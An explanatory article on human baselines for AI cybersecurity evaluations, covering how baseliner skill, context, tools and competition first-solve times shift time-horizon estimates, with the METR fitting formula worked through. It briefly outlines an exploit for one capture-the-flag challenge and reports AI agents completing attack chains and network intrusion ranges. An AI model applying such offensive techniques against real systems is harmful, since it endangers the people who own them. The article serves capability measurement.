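# Who counts as a skilled practitioner in human baselines for AI security evaluations

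## What is a human baseline, and what has to be decided about the person in it?

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task, used for comparison with an AI system on the same task. In cybersecurity, evaluators usually measure time. They hire a competent person, called a baseliner, and record how long that person takes to, for example, break into a deliberately vulnerable server. In a statement such as "this system can do three-hour hacking tasks", the three hours are the time a person needs, and the AI system may need far less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most studies in this field borrow METR's method.

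The obvious alternative is to report the percentage of test questions an AI system gets right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that percentages rank systems without showing how far apart they are. A rise from 40% to 60% might be a small improvement or an enormous one. Once every new system scores close to 100%, the test also no longer separates them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time humans take to complete a task as a common scale for systems as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

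The time a task takes people is a decent but uneven proxy for how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

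### What a security task looks like

The shortest tasks are single terminal commands, each one line typed into a computer's text interface. Peters (2025) wrote 200 of these for *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, and they take a person between one and thirty seconds. The AI system has to either write the whole command from a plain-English description or fill in one missing option.

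Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, the puzzles used in hacking competitions, come next. The competitor receives a vulnerable program, website or encrypted file, and has to exploit the weakness to recover a hidden string called the flag. In Cybench, a widely used collection of challenges from four competitions, the scorer just looks for the reference flag in the submitted answer (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026). Difficulty varies widely. Peters estimates that beginners' challenges written for high-school students take minutes at most. The first team to solve the hardest Cybench challenge took 25 hours. Another, first solved in about seven and a half hours, involves a service that stores access keys. The competitor works out how the service checks whether it already holds a key, then registers a specially built value that makes the service mistake a second value for a stored one and grant administrator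 access.

CTF challenges are puzzles designed to be solvable, and Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, calls them a narrow slice of real offensive work. Reproducing a known vulnerability is closer to practice. The task is to make an attack work against real software, using a flaw listed in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *PACEbench* (2025) includes 17 such challenges from platforms where many people had already tried them, and grades their difficulty by the share who succeeded. This pass rate is also a human baseline, but it can't be converted into the time a person needs to complete the task.

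The largest tasks take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in a row. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs two. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both as imitations of small, undefended company networks that the attacker has already entered. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. In tests of systems released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to roughly 6 of the 14 hours. That run covered about two thirds of the steps but less than half of the estimated time, which illustrates why evaluators prefer hours to a count of steps. A newer system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, later completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

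### The time-horizon formula

A time horizon is the human task length at which an AI system is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To compute it, Kwa and colleagues ran each AI system about eight times on each task and then fitted this curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted probability that the AI system completes the task.
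- t is the human time for the task: the geometric mean of the times of the baseliners who succeeded. For two successful attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).
- h is the AI system's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, a positive number. The larger it is, the faster success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

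When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it only rescales β. Base 2 is convenient because each doubling of the task length then lowers the number inside σ by β.

Suppose an imaginary system has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, and a task takes people 30 minutes. The horizon is four times the task's length, so log₂ 120 − log₂ 30 = 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the system should succeed on about 77% of attempts at tasks of that length. For an eight-hour task, the difference is −2 and the predicted success rate is about 23%.

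The same curve gives the 80% horizon. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3 halvings, which reduces 120 minutes to about 24. This fivefold gap is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap is also easy to overlook. AISI reports its security results at 80%, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. With the slope used here, the same system would have a 50% horizon of around 80 minutes.

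A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may also succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the human time comes from

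The fit estimates h and β from the AI system's results, but t is an input, fixed before any AI system attempts the task. In item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and university exams, a question's difficulty is estimated from who answers it correctly. Kwa and colleagues deliberately use human completion times as the measure of difficulty instead.

Running the AI system another thousand times will narrow the uncertainty about its success rate, but it can't reveal an error in the human time t. If a task took four hours because the baseliners had the wrong background for it, the fit still gives any AI system that solves it credit for a four-hour task. Doubling every human time in a study would double every horizon, with no change in any AI system.

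METR's original set had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single-step software actions lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, lasting from one minute to 30 hours, came from a collection called HCAST. The other seven were the eight-hour machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. Some of the tasks concern cybersecurity, but most are software engineering or machine learning. The method needs little change for security work, but the numbers from these tasks don't carry over, and METR expects horizons in different fields to differ by orders of magnitude.

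The human time t for a task can be a timed baseline, measured on people who did the task, or an estimate by an expert who did not do it. Kwa and colleagues had timed baselines for 148 tasks and relied on estimates for 21. Estimates outnumber timed baselines among long tasks, which are more expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those 31. In security, AISI has timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks it uses to calculate its time horizons. Peters, a software engineer working on a hobby budget, estimated most human times with help from an AI model and took the Cybench times largely from first solve times.

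These numbers now matter a good deal. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its mostly software tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public AI systems' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. For offensive security, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (The Decoder) reports a horizon of about three hours for the best systems of early 2026, based on a study by Lyptus Research. AISI has since found that the newest systems solve nearly all of its longest tasks, which go up to 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times no larger than the ordinary spread between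 people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Four decisions about the person

Each t is the time a study claims to report for a particular kind of person, the reference practitioner. "A skilled professional" does not describe that person precisely enough, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a small company runs a web application for sharing documents. The evaluator hides a file in the administrator's folder and provides an ordinary user account and the source code. The task is to find a flaw in the application and use it to read the file. In the starting case, the reference practitioner is a penetration tester (someone clients pay to break into their systems) with five years' experience. The tester has never seen this application, uses the usual tools but no AI, and logs only the hours spent working. Each row of the table changes one thing about this case,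 and all the times are invented.

| Decision | Who does the task, and how | Invented human time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Experienced tester, new to the code, no AI, working hours only | 10 hours |
| Skill | A specialist in exactly this type of flaw | 4 hours |
| Skill | A tester in the first year of the job | 35 hours |
| Context | An equally skilled tester who helped to write the application | 1.5 hours |
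| Tools | The same tester with an AI coding assistant | 3 hours |
| Time counted | The same tester, on the clock from Monday 9 a.m. to Wednesday 11 a.m. | 50 hours |

Skill includes both general experience and how well a person's expertise matches the task, since a very good cryptographer may be slow at web application problems. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average.

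Context is what the person knows about this particular target before starting. The tester in the starting case has low context, and the one who helped write the application has high context. METR advises treating its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

Evaluators used to decide only which debuggers or scanners the human could use. They now also have to decide whether to allow AI, and allowing it makes the baseline depend partly on the technology it is supposed to measure.

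The last decision is how to count the hours. Active time is the time the person spent working, while elapsed time also includes breaks such as nights and meetings. If a baseliner gives up after 20 hours, the attempt is censored, meaning that the task would have taken that person more than 20 hours, but how much more is unknown. Researchers need a rule for handling such attempts.

Suppose an AI system reads the hidden file in half of its attempts. An evaluator could truthfully report that it succeeds half the time on a 90-minute task, or on a 50-hour task, and the two reports would give readers very different ideas of what it can do. The choice of human time also changes predictions. For the imaginary system with the two-hour horizon, the formula predicts success on this task 56% of the time if t is 1.5 hours, 20% if t is 10 hours and 6% if t is 50 hours. At most one of these predictions can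 be right, and the one to trust is the one whose t comes from the same kind of person, working under the same rules, as the human times used to calculate h.

The nearly sevenfold gap between the newcomer and the insider in the invented example is, if anything, modest. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real software issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code.

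## How skilled must the reference practitioner be?

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as baseliners. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. The software engineers have more experience than the security professionals, so METR's human times for security tasks tend to come from less experienced people than its times for software tasks.

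In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, published a list of its limitations through METR. Kwa noted that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster than these baseliners. Kwa treats the choice of skill level as a judgement call and thinks it matters most to apply it consistently.

Kwa and colleagues timed METR's own employees on tasks of under a minute and outside contractors on longer ones. On the longest tasks, the contractors often failed more than half the time, in some cases because they lacked the expertise. Only successful attempts count, so the time for a hard task comes from the contractors skilled enough to finish it. The reference practitioner therefore probably becomes more skilled as the tasks get longer, even though the pool of contractors stays the same.

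Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding (relaying network traffic through another machine). Someone who did such tasks every week would save much of that time.

### How far apart people are on the same tasks

The most direct comparison of times comes from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), which surveyed 29 people who had tried the puzzles of Austria's national hacking competition. On one task involving a compiled program, self-described beginners reported taking 3.0 hours, nearly five times the 0.62 hours reported by self-described experts. These figures are shaky because people were recalling their times from the previous year's competition, and only about four of the 29 called themselves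 experts.

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran a more controlled comparison in 2024. It hired five testers: a principal with over 20 years' experience, a staff tester, two seniors and a junior. They had 40 hours to solve as many of 104 new web challenges as they could. The principal solved 85% (about 88) and the staff tester 59%. All five together solved 91 (87.5%), only about three more than the principal alone, which suggests that on these challenges the most skilled tester can do nearly everything the others can.

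This data is old and comes from a vendor, and five people are too few to separate the effect of seniority from individual differences. XBOW's own product also scored 85%, so the company benefited from comparing it with a very strong human. Other researchers can at least repeat the test with different people, since Waisman (2024) announced the public release of all 104 challenges in *XBOW validation benchmarks*.

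On a real network, practitioners mostly don't sort into clear skill levels. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The participants had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. Each found at least one critical flaw, one that gave system or administrator access, and together they found 49 distinct valid flaws. Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines in ten hours, so what each person found depended a lot on where they happened to look.

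To rank the participants, Lin and colleagues gave each flaw points for severity and for technical complexity. Severity ranges from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity depends on whether the participant actually exploited the flaw:

- exploited: detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty
- confirmed but not exploited: detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty

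For example, a participant who exploits a critical flaw in outdated server software, with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploitation difficulty of 5, earns 8 + 2 + 5 = 15 points. One who only confirms that the flaw exists earns 8 + 2 − 1 = 9.

The table lists the ten people by total score, along with how they rated their own skill on a scale from 0 (no experience) to 10 (global expert). Web exploitation means attacking websites and web applications. Binary exploitation means attacking compiled programs, for example by corrupting their memory.

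| Place | Total score | Severity points | Own rating: overall | Own rating: web | Own rating: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.4 | 44 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 45 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 68.4 | 41 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 65.0 | 39 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 53.0 | 29 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 48.0 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 26 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 26.4 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
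| 10 | 25.4 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The best score is 4.4 times the worst, even though everyone tested could truthfully call themselves a cybersecurity professional. The last-placed person would need 44 hours to match what the winner did in ten only if points kept coming at a steady rate, and a weaker tester may never find the harder flaws.

The winner had also investigated the university's public systems before the official start, so part of that lead may come from preparation. Even in a group of ten, who counts as the top specialist depends on what the evaluator rewards. The winner came first because of the points for complexity. On severity alone, the person in third place would have won easily and the winner would have come third.

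### What credentials miss

Years of experience are the easiest thing to report, but the kind of experience matters a lot. The main subject of Schachner and Wachter's study was a computer science student who had operated and engineered computer systems for about six years, slightly more than METR's average. But the student had never done a penetration test or a hacking puzzle, and Schachner and Wachter reasonably classed the student as a novice.

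Job titles have a similar problem, since a senior tester at one firm may be a junior at another. The person in seventh place in the university study runs a penetration-testing firm, but running a firm takes many abilities unrelated to finding flaws quickly.

Certificates at least require an exam. Lin and colleagues defend them as evidence of competence by citing surveys in which employers prefer certified staff. They also cite salaries of $63,000 to $152,000 for holders of the OSCP, a well-known practical hacking qualification. This is evidence of what employers value, not of how fast a holder works. The study's own results offer little support either. Four OSCP holders scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4, and the last two scores were the lowest in the study. Lin and colleagues list no certificate for the person who came second.

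Such a certificate works better as a minimum requirement. A baseliner who holds one is unlikely to be a complete beginner, but holders vary widely in ability. The same goes for published vulnerabilities. The person in ninth place had discovered a critical flaw in an application with over 5,000 users, which proves that they could find such a flaw once, with no time limit.

Participants' self-ratings matched their results surprisingly well. The four people who rated their overall hacking skill at 8 were the top three and the person in seventh place. They averaged about 84 points, while the four who chose 6 averaged about 46. With only ten people, this could easily be luck. Still, self-ratings are easy to collect, and they are more useful when the question concerns a particular speciality.

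Some studies describe the reference practitioner only with a label. AISI, for example, estimates how long each of its shorter tasks would take "a cyber expert". That phrase might cover all ten people in the university study and everyone XBOW hired except perhaps the junior.

### Certifying people by what they can do

Competition results measure performance directly. Hack The Box, a hacking-training company, treats the top 5% of teams in its NeuroGrid competition as elite. The event lasted three days and had 36 challenges in nine technical fields, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Of the 1,078 teams, 958 worked without AI agents, and the best human team solved every challenge.

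These ranks belong to teams, and a team can cover nine fields with several specialists, none of whom could have achieved its rank alone. A percentile also depends on who else enters. The top 5% of a student event may be weaker than the middle of a professional one.

Evaluators can also rank individuals on a timed test. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people at reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Basque and colleagues, in which 48 people analysed two programs. Basque and colleagues scored each person by dividing the number of points understood, out of seven per program, by the time taken. This rate distinguished self-declared experts from novices, which suggests that even a short test can usefully sort people by skill.

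Doria and colleagues used the rate to choose a group of top performers as the human standard. An AI system passed if a statistical test could rule out that its average score was a point or more below theirs. Three of the nine AI systems passed on both programs. This comparison is more demanding than one with all 48 people, and it defines skill much more clearly than a phrase like "experienced analysts".

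It has a weakness, though, because people qualified for the top group by their results on the same two programs that the AI systems then faced. Suppose ten equally skilled people attempt a task and luck alone spreads their times between two and eight hours. An evaluator who calls the fastest three "experts" will report a time of two or three hours, which those three probably couldn't repeat on the next task. Real differences in skill reduce this distortion but don't eliminate it.

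The remedy is to screen people on one task and time them on another. For instance, a web puzzle that takes about an hour could qualify someone for a longer web task. This screening would add paid hours, and it would reveal little about how well the same person handles cryptography.

### A good web tester may be a beginner at binary exploitation

The self-ratings in the university study show how uneven one person's skills can be. The ten professionals rated themselves, on average, 7.4 for web exploitation and 4.9 for binary exploitation. Five of them rated themselves at least four points higher for web than for binary. The person who runs a penetration-testing firm chose 8 for web exploitation, 3 for binary exploitation and 2 for reverse engineering. A study could accurately describe this person as a professional with a strong record and still measure a very slow time on a binary task.

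The ratings are also somewhat related to the results. Most of the flaws on the university network were problems such as default passwords, exposed services, outdated software and badly built websites. The two people who rated themselves 9 for web took the first two places, and the one who chose 4 came last. The ratings for binary exploitation show no such pattern. The last-placed person rated themselves higher for binary exploitation than for web, and might have finished much higher on different tasks.

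Evaluators can deal with this by matching people to tasks. In early 2026, Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals up to $100 an hour for tasks matched to their skills in areas such as binary exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. The minimum commitment was 6 to 12 hours, with over 30 available for strong matches. Ten professionals took part in the resulting study, according to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* by Peters, whose earlier work led to Lyptus. With ten people spread across this many specialities, the time for a given type of task may come from only one or two of them.

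Matching changes what the human time means. The times below are invented.

| Who does the task | Web task | Binary task |
|---|---|---|
| Web specialist | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Binary specialist | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Geometric mean of the two | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Whichever specialist matches the task | 2 hours | 3 hours |

With matching, an AI system that solves both tasks gets credit for a 2-hour task and a 3-hour task. If both people attempt both tasks and the evaluator takes the geometric mean of their times on each task, the same system gets credit for a 4-hour task and a 7.7-hour task.

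The argument for matching is that the 20-hour figure mostly reflects the web specialist's training. Much of that time would go on learning how memory corruption works, which a firm with a binary specialist on staff would never pay for. The argument against it is that no single person can do the two tasks in two and three hours. Those times describe a small team in which the right person always gets the job. An AI system that works at specialist level in both fields is more useful than either specialist, and matched times don't reflect that breadth.

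In practice, matching the practitioner's specialty to the task seems the better choice for timing it. The AI system's breadth is also worth reporting, but an evaluator can do that directly by listing the fields in which the system succeeds. Including breadth in the measured hours makes a task look long merely because someone from another specialty attempted it.

### When the task defeats the people chosen

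Less skilled participants may leave no completion time to record. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial for AISI on 157 people below expert level, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial divided them into novices and technical participants, and the technical group included people with some background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI chatbots from 2025.

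The participants faced three attack chains, each a series of linked steps leading to a complete attack. They had eight hours for the harder challenges. In every tier, nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these speed-ups were not statistically significant. If they were exact, AI would reduce the ratio of novice to technical completion times by about a third (1.4 / 2.2 = 0.64). Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of a larger benefit for novices as limited.

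For a human baseline, the failures are more informative than the speed-ups. They show that people in these two tiers need more than eight hours for the harder chains, but they leave open whether a professional penetration tester would need two hours or two weeks, because the trial's participants were less skilled.

In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. This is good evidence that a novice with an AI agent can now do things that a novice with a 2025 chatbot could not. It is not evidence that the agent can do more than eight hours of expert work. Estimating a time horizon would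 require timing an expert on the same chains.

### A typical professional or a top specialist?

An evaluator who can choose among practitioners still has to decide how skilled the reference practitioner should be. The university study shows how much this decision can change the headline. Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS, an AI agent system they had built. Its better version scored 95.2 points, compared with a median of 59 for the ten professionals. That is 1.6 times the typical participant's score and about 15% below the best participant's. An evaluator could fairly report either that AI outperforms security professionals or that it falls short of the best one.

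One reason to use a typical professional as the reference is that readers probably already have one in mind. When they hear that a task takes a professional three hours, they probably imagine someone an ordinary company could hire, not one of the best hackers in the country. A typical result is also easier for another team to reproduce. If Lin and colleagues had recruited an eleventh person, the median would have stayed between 53 and 65, but a brilliant newcomer could have raised the top score by any amount.

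Typical professionals can't finish the hardest tasks. XBOW's staff tester left 41% of the challenges unsolved after 40 hours. Evaluators now need hard tasks most, because the newest AI systems solve nearly all the easier ones. If only exceptional people finish and only finishers count, a study ends up using top specialists, even though its description of the pool suggests ordinary professionals.

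Top specialists avoid some of this because they complete more of the tasks and spend less time looking things up, so their hours come closer to measuring the work itself. They are also the right comparison for testing whether AI can do things that the best human attackers cannot.

On the other hand, a top specialist may finish quickly because they have seen a nearly identical flaw before, so the time mostly reflects memory. Their speed can also make an AI system sound less dangerous than it is. Suppose a task takes a top specialist two hours and an ordinary professional eight. Calling it a two-hour task is cautious when claiming that AI has overtaken the experts. But for a hospital worried about ordinary criminals, it understates how much skilled work the AI system saves those criminals.

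The more sensible default is a practising professional who specialises in the kind of task being tested. Such people are common enough that a study can hire several for each task, and their completion times don't include a week of learning a new field. If they can't finish a task, evaluators will need someone more skilled and should report where the standard changed.

Hiring several specialists for each of dozens of long tasks is expensive, while hacking competitions produce solve times for free. But Peters, who has used such times, concedes that they measure the speed of the fastest group, not of a typical expert.

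## Can solve times from hacking competitions stand in for a practitioner's time?

Lin and colleagues paid $2,000 for each professional they tested. Competition organisers pay only for prizes, and far more people take part. In March 2025, 8,129 teams with 18,369 players registered for Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual competition. The server logs when each team submits each flag, so an evaluator can get human times for dozens of tasks from a scoreboard.

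Competitors also have reasons to hurry, since the first team to solve a challenge receives prestige and extra points or a prize, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). A large field also makes it more likely that a very hard task will have a solve time, because only one team has to finish it. METR's contractors, by comparison, often failed its longest tasks.

Competition challenges are usually new. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions during 2025, partly because the models could not have seen the answers in training. The entrants ranged from high-school students to professional researchers.

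Full records of submission times are hard to get. Peters hoped to collect them from competition websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible. First solve times are easier to find because organisers often announce them during the event.

### What a first solve time measures

A first solve time (competitors call it "first blood") is the lowest time in the whole field, so it depends on how many teams enter. Suppose a challenge takes the typical team 8 hours, and about two thirds of teams need between 4 and 16 hours. Every team starts immediately and works on nothing else. If F(t) is the share of teams able to finish within time t, then for n teams working independently:

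chance that nobody has finished by time t = (1 − F(t))ⁿ

If solve times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale), about 0.7% of teams can finish within 1 hour 27 minutes. Among 100 teams, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is that fast, because the chance that none is that fast is 0.993^100, or roughly 0.5. The table gives the median first solve time for different numbers of teams.

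| Teams entering | Median first solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 1,000 | 52 minutes |

The challenge and the typical team are the same in every row, but the first solve time falls by a factor of nine. The effect may be smaller in real competitions because many registered teams barely take part, and even the best team needs some minimum time to read the files and write an exploit.

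Next, a team is usually several people. The Cyber Apocalypse teams had 2.3 players on average. The scoreboard shows the same two hours whether four people worked on a challenge together, which is eight hours of labour, or the team's cryptographer solved it alone while the other three did something else, which is two.

The way solves are timed creates an error in the opposite direction. Organisers often publish only the time of day when a team submitted a flag, so evaluators count from the start of the event and include any time the team spent on other challenges first. The three teams below are invented.

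| Team | Time spent on other challenges first | Work on this challenge | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| B | None | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| C | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours |

The first solve time is 2.5 hours, although team A needed only one hour of work. It equals the median working time only because the error from using the fastest team and the error from using clock time happen to cancel out here. There is no reason to expect that in general.

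Delays distort the times for easy challenges most. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late in one competition. That delay hardly matters for a six-hour challenge, but it turns a two-minute solve into a 34-minute one. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams and would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

The winners of hacking competitions are very likely among the fastest people at competition puzzles, though not necessarily the most skilled in the field, since some of the best professionals probably never compete. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, asked the fastest human teams in one competition how they had kept up with AI agents. The teams credited long experience as competitive players and familiarity with the standard techniques for such puzzles. A good penetration tester who has never competed could take several times as long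 as the winners.

### Where Cybench's times come from

Cybench popularised first solve times as a measure of difficulty for AI. Earlier collections of CTF challenges relied on points that organisers assigned before the event, which are only a guess about difficulty. Zhang and colleagues chose Cybench's 40 tasks from four competition series and worked out the times differently for each series.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | How the researchers obtained the time |
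|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse 2024 (Hack The Box) | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the event |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, minus the challenge's release time |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, minus the start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimated from organisers' messages |

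The Hack The Box figures only approximate first solve times, because they cover just the eight teams that solved every challenge. A team that missed one challenge may have solved another sooner than any of the eight. The eight teams also had to do all the other challenges, which probably lengthened some of their times.

One of the HKCert times is an educated guess. The organisers released a second batch of challenges four hours into the event without listing what was in it. At 4 hours 52 minutes, they announced that four teams had solved a challenge about bypassing one-time passwords. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this challenge was in the second batch, because the organisers had labelled it easy, and recorded a time of 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the same method would have given 4 hours 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues explain this assumption and warn that first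 solve times depend on the competition.

The 40 first solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Half are 51 minutes or less, and only one exceeds eight hours. The next longest is 7 hours 34 minutes. Cybench's evidence about tasks longer than a working day therefore comes from one team's time on one cryptography puzzle, and that time may well include sleep.

Still, the times rank the tasks well by difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI models in 2024, at least one model solved 8 of the 11 tasks with first solve times up to 11 minutes. None solved any of the 29 longer tasks without hints. But Peters notes that by November 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a Cybench subset on the first attempt.

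First solve times can rank tasks well even if they don't match the time a working professional needs. If every first solve time were a fifth of the professional's time, the tasks would stay in the same order and separate just as cleanly at 11 minutes. But an evaluator would describe a task that takes a professional 55 minutes as an 11-minute task.

### Using the median of the strongest teams

An evaluator with access to the organiser's data can avoid some of these problems. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse in March 2025 and received data from the organiser, Hack The Box. The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and placed 859th.

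Petrov and Volkov measured human times from when a team first opened a challenge, by downloading its files or launching its server, to when the team submitted the flag. This excludes time the team spent on other challenges before opening this one. It still includes time away from the challenge if the team downloads everything in the first five minutes, or opens a challenge, gives up and returns the next day.

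The researchers then used leaderboard position as a measure of expertise. Their main chart uses the median solve time for each challenge among the top 1% of human teams, which is about 80 teams if the percentage refers to all registered teams. Fitting METR's curve to these times gives a 50% horizon of 1.3 hours, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

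The median solve time of the top 1% depends much less on how many teams enter than the first solve time does. If twice as many similar teams entered, the fastest time would probably fall, but the median of the top 1% should stay roughly the same.

However, the summary of Petrov and Volkov's paper describes the result as about one hour of effort for a "median human CTF participant". That phrase suggests an ordinary entrant, but the chart shows the median of an elite group. Only 3,994 of the 8,129 registered teams solved at least one challenge, so the median registered team solved nothing and has no solve time.

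Petrov and Volkov also recalculated the horizon with larger and smaller groups of top teams and got estimates of a similar order of magnitude. This is only somewhat reassuring, because horizons of 40 minutes and three hours would also have a similar order of magnitude but would lead to quite different headlines.

The horizon may also change less than the teams' skill does. Adding weaker teams raises the median solve time on easy challenges, which those teams solve slowly. On the hardest challenges, the median still comes from strong teams because, as with METR's contractors, only those who finish count. The "top 10%" may therefore be nearly the same people as the "top 1%" on the tasks that matter most for a long horizon.

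The apparent advantage of AI depends on which teams are compared. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition, teams with AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. These are solve rates and can't be converted into hours.

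### Peters's six-minute horizon

Peters's July 2025 study shows how first solve times can affect results for tasks that have no competition records. Peters combined five datasets, with 552 tasks in total, to cover work ranging from typing a command to a day of hacking.

| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Some done by hand, the rest estimated |
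| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimated with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimated with AI help, using easier Cybench tasks as reference points |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimated with AI help, using Cybench tasks as reference points |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Mostly first solve times |

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. METR had found a horizon of around 60 minutes for software tasks.

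Peters suggested two kinds of explanation for the tenfold gap. Hacking may be harder for AI, since a single mistake can break a chain of exploits and the target gives little feedback about what went wrong. Or the human times may be too short, because they came from elite teams racing each other, whereas METR timed hired professionals.

A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong pressed the second point, and Peters (2025) agreed that it "could be a significant contributor" to the low horizon, since Cybench was also the main reference for the other CTF estimates. If Cybench lists a task that takes a professional four hours as a 40-minute one, an estimator who uses it as a reference will probably also assign about 40 minutes to a similar university challenge, so the error can spread from 40 tasks to 190.

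The effect of using the fastest team's time could be large enough to matter. In the invented example above, taking the fastest of 1,000 teams shortened the human time ninefold, which is nearly as large as the gap between Peters's result and METR's. But Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls (commands or other actions) on the CTF challenges, so some models may have failed because they ran out of tool calls.

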